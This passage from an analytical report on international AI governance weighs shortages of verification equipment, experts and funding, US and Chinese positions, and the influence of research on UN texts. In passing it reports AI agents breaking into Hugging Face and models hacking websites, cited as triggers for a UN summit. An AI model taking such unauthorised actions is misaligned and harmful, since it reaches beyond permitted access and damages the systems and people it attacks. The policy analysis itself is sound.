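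The shortage is worst in the poorest countries. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said before the Bridgetown summit that many governments lack the talent and computing power to develop AI. The roughly 25 countries that the World Bank classes as low-income have only six incident response teams between them, so most presumably have none. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN supports a network of 27 AI training centres in five regions. However, officials who learn to use AI there may not learn to test it.

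### What training supplies

Training programmes in AI governance produce more policy analysts than inspectors. GovAI runs three-month fellowships for people starting out in research, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, places technical specialists in US government offices. Neither programme trains people to inspect data centres for a treaty body.

Nuclear training is more practical. IAEA inspectors have practised measuring real nuclear material at Los Alamos since 1980, and the UN has run disarmament fellowships for young diplomats since 1979. The inspectors then use what they learned in their jobs. An engineer who wanted to become an AI inspector would have no employer, which probably limits the supply of such inspectors more than a lack of courses does.

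The two fields have begun to learn from each other. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a roundtable in Washington on 10 February 2026, five days after New START expired. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists lessons for AI from the nuclear age as one of its two themes. Roundtables help people make contacts, but they don't train people to verify treaties.

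Governments can also find people quickly once they reach an agreement. The United States set up its INF inspection agency in January 1988 and had inspectors at Soviet missile sites by July. However, it could recruit officers and linguists already in the armed forces. For AI, most people with equivalent knowledge work for the companies that inspectors would visit, so a government would have to hire them away or train its own.

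### Would more money help?

More money would help most with engineering. Researchers have designed several verification methods that they have barely tested outside a laboratory. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, think a small team could demonstrate their device for data centre cables in a few months. Five engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $1 million for six months.

A field test would cost more. Suppose that one team runs 1,000 AI chips for a year and tries to hide a training run, while another team tries to catch it with sensors and network taps. At the price of $30,000 a chip that Baker and colleagues use, the budget would be roughly:

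1,000 × $30,000 + 20 engineers × $400,000 = $38 million

This total leaves out electricity and the building, but renting the chips could make the test cheaper. The total is less than a quarter of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving awarded to a single organisation in July 2026, so one large donor could pay for the test. A first test inside one country would need no treaty, but it would need a company that let outsiders attach equipment to its machines, and a donor cannot guarantee that.

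The field would find it harder to absorb a large increase in research grants. If the rough estimate of 48 to 240 people is right, doubling the field's spending within a year would mean finding about as many new people. A three-month fellowship is not enough to train a graduate as a senior verification expert. Some of the money would probably raise salaries or pay the same people to write more papers.

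Nuclear arms control is an obvious field to recruit from. American inspectors have not visited a Russian missile base since 2020, and Toma feared that experts would leave the nuclear field as its funding shrank. Donors interested in AI could pay some of these experts to work on both problems. Hiring too many of them full time would worsen the nuclear field's shortage when the United States and Russia may need inspectors again.

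People close to policy are more concerned about acting on existing research than about a lack of it. Rebecca Finlay heads Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies, campaigners and academics together. She said in an interview for GZERO Media's *How AI safety must evolve as agentic AI advances* (2026) that many of the questions about AI safety already had answers and that the challenge was now to put them into practice. Head Topics reports that Gill made a similar point before Bridgetown. He thought the world was in a good position analytically and that action had to catch up.

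They seem right about incident reporting and independent testing, where governments have plenty of sensible proposals. But they are too optimistic about verification, since nobody has shown that inspectors can detect a hidden training run in a working data centre.

The case for more money is simpler for developing countries. No one has firmly committed money to the capacity fund that Guterres proposed. A country that wants its own testing team has to pay salaries every year, and better research in Oxford or Washington doesn't provide that money. Even so, closing this funding gap would not bring the two leading powers closer to an agreement.

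### Do the leading powers want an agreement?

The summer of 2026 was a fairly good test of whether alarming events change governments' minds. The United States had rejected international oversight of AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, according to an NBC News report listed in MIT's *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* (2025). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Gill said in an interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that close to 50 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the 2025 assembly and 135 did in 2026. Gill named incidents in which models hacked into websites as the reason for holding the Bridgetown summit.

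The American position on global institutions hardly changed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that concerns about controlling AI did not justify halting progress or creating global institutions to restrain it, according to AP's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The United States agreed that month to an incident channel with China, so the events may have made it more willing to exchange warnings, though not to accept limits.

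China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that countries should be free to choose their AI technology, and urged them to promote open-source models. AP reports that he also warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony", but did not name them. His message is popular in countries that can't afford American products, but promoting open-source models is hard to reconcile with strict limits on frontier AI, because inspectors cannot track published weights.

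The governments that push hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI built elsewhere, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek article based on Wall Street Journal reporting. The article adds that many analysts doubt a global standards body could achieve much without American and Chinese support. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the Journal that he hears President Trump say that the only thing that matters is beating China.

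Famous supporters have not changed this. The 2025 call for AI red lines had more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and staff of the leading AI companies. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that they would struggle to turn their words into action. The call's deadline, the end of 2026, is about to pass without a negotiation.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that even a detailed design can fail. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to add inspections, and had a draft of about 200 pages when the United States rejected it in July 2001. Fujimoto and Benz blame the convention's weak verification on the number of governments and companies involved, the global spread of research skills, and the fact that the same research can serve medicine or weapons. All of this applies to AI too, and they expect software to be even harder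 to check.

However, the American objections in 2001 were partly technical. Officials argued that the inspections would expose companies' secrets and still fail to catch cheats. Better inspection methods would have weakened both arguments, though they might not have changed the decision. Research on verification could therefore make a government somewhat more willing to sign an AI agreement, even if it can't make the government want one.

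### Are prepared designs useful in a crisis?

Supporters of treaty research reply that political will can appear suddenly, and that governments will then use whatever plans they can find. The end of the Soviet Union provides a good precedent. In November 1991 Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist, briefed American senators on a new study of the danger that Soviet nuclear weapons would end up in the wrong hands. Within weeks, Congress had authorised up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle them.

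The political will existed before the study. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were already looking for a way to act, and the study gave them a clear plan while other politicians were paying attention. The case was also easier than an AI treaty would be, because it only required Congress to offer money and Moscow to accept help.

Without a suitable plan, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic's Fable 5, and the company ended up switching the model off for everyone. Two governments that had to write an emergency agreement in a week might act just as clumsily.

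The reply is therefore a good reason to prepare, but it supports some kinds of preparation more than others. Lawyers could adapt an existing draft within weeks, whereas engineers might need years to build and test monitoring equipment. Governments already have dozens of papers recommending an international agency, so another would add little.

### Have research proposals reached official texts?

The UN's scientific panel has the clearer history. In September 2023 Guterres told the General Assembly that the IAEA, the civil aviation organisation ICAO and the IPCC were possible models for governing AI, and promised to appoint an advisory body (*UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*). In September 2024 that body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, which recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. GZERO Media's *UN's first global framework for AI governance*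 describes the report as the first truly global approach. States promised in the Global Digital Compact that same month to create both the panel and the dialogue, and the General Assembly did so in August 2025, according to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat.

The advisory body's influence is therefore well documented, but it is much less clear that academic papers mattered. Lewis Ho and his colleagues proposed an expert commission in July 2023, two months before Guterres spoke, but Canada and France had already announced in 2018 a panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. A UN official could have taken the idea from either proposal, or directly from climate diplomacy.

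The advisory body also recommended a global fund, which still has no named donors. It didn't recommend an international agency at that stage, but thought that if the risks became more serious, states might need one with powers to monitor and verify. So far, states have accepted the recommendations that cost little and give nobody power over them.

The second proposal is an international institution that would convene states when AI systems cross a capability threshold. The call that Finland and Norway led in September 2026 asks states to "explore" such an institution. OpenAI had proposed an agency with powers above a capability threshold in 2023. The Millennium Project (2025), a futures research group, later recommended a feasibility study for a UN agency on artificial general intelligence, which is close to what the call requests.

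No evidence has emerged that either text influenced the call. A simpler explanation is the recent break-ins by AI systems, which the signatories themselves cited, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also seem to have worked quickly. Reporter.gr reports that the published text was two pages long, and that Støre recalled the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreeing to join within ten minutes of receiving his message.

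Researchers probably supplied some of the language. The term "capability threshold" comes from policy papers and companies' safety frameworks, and few heads of government would have used it in 2022. This influence is real but limited, because leaders can borrow a phrase without accepting the powers that researchers attached to it.

Carney has separately proposed a global body for "technological stability". It sounds like the Geotechnology Stability Board that the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested in 2023. But Carney chaired the Financial Stability Board for seven years, so he could easily have thought of the idea independently.

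Guterres welcomed the September call, including its clause on an institution, the day it appeared, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, later said that the Bridgetown summit had heeded the call (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*). This is a generous reading by one of the call's sponsors, because in Bridgetown Guterres asked states for a risk management framework but did not ask them to create the institution.

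### Which gaps matter most?

The table ranks the gaps by how much closing each one would improve the chance of a binding agreement on frontier AI. If Washington and Beijing opened negotiations, the shortages of tested equipment and government experts would quickly become the most urgent problems, because delegates would need both to settle the details.

| Rank | Gap | Main evidence | Confidence |
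|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | American and Chinese willingness to accept binding limits and inspections | The US still opposed global governance after the July incidents; China promotes open models | High that this is the main obstacle; low that it is permanent |
| 2 | Verification equipment tested in working data centres | Published work consists mostly of designs and small laboratory tests | High that the gap exists; moderate that filling it would make governments more willing |
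| 3 | Engineers, lawyers and diplomats who can advise governments | One team drafts most treaty text, and many technical experts work for AI companies | Moderate, because nobody has counted them properly |
| 4 | Testing and incident response in poorer countries | Low-income countries have six response teams, and the proposed fund has no named donors | High that the need is real; low that meeting it would bring the leading powers closer |
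| 5 | Money for research and unofficial dialogues | One donor could pay for a field test, but the field has few senior people to hire | Moderate, because estimates of current spending are rough |
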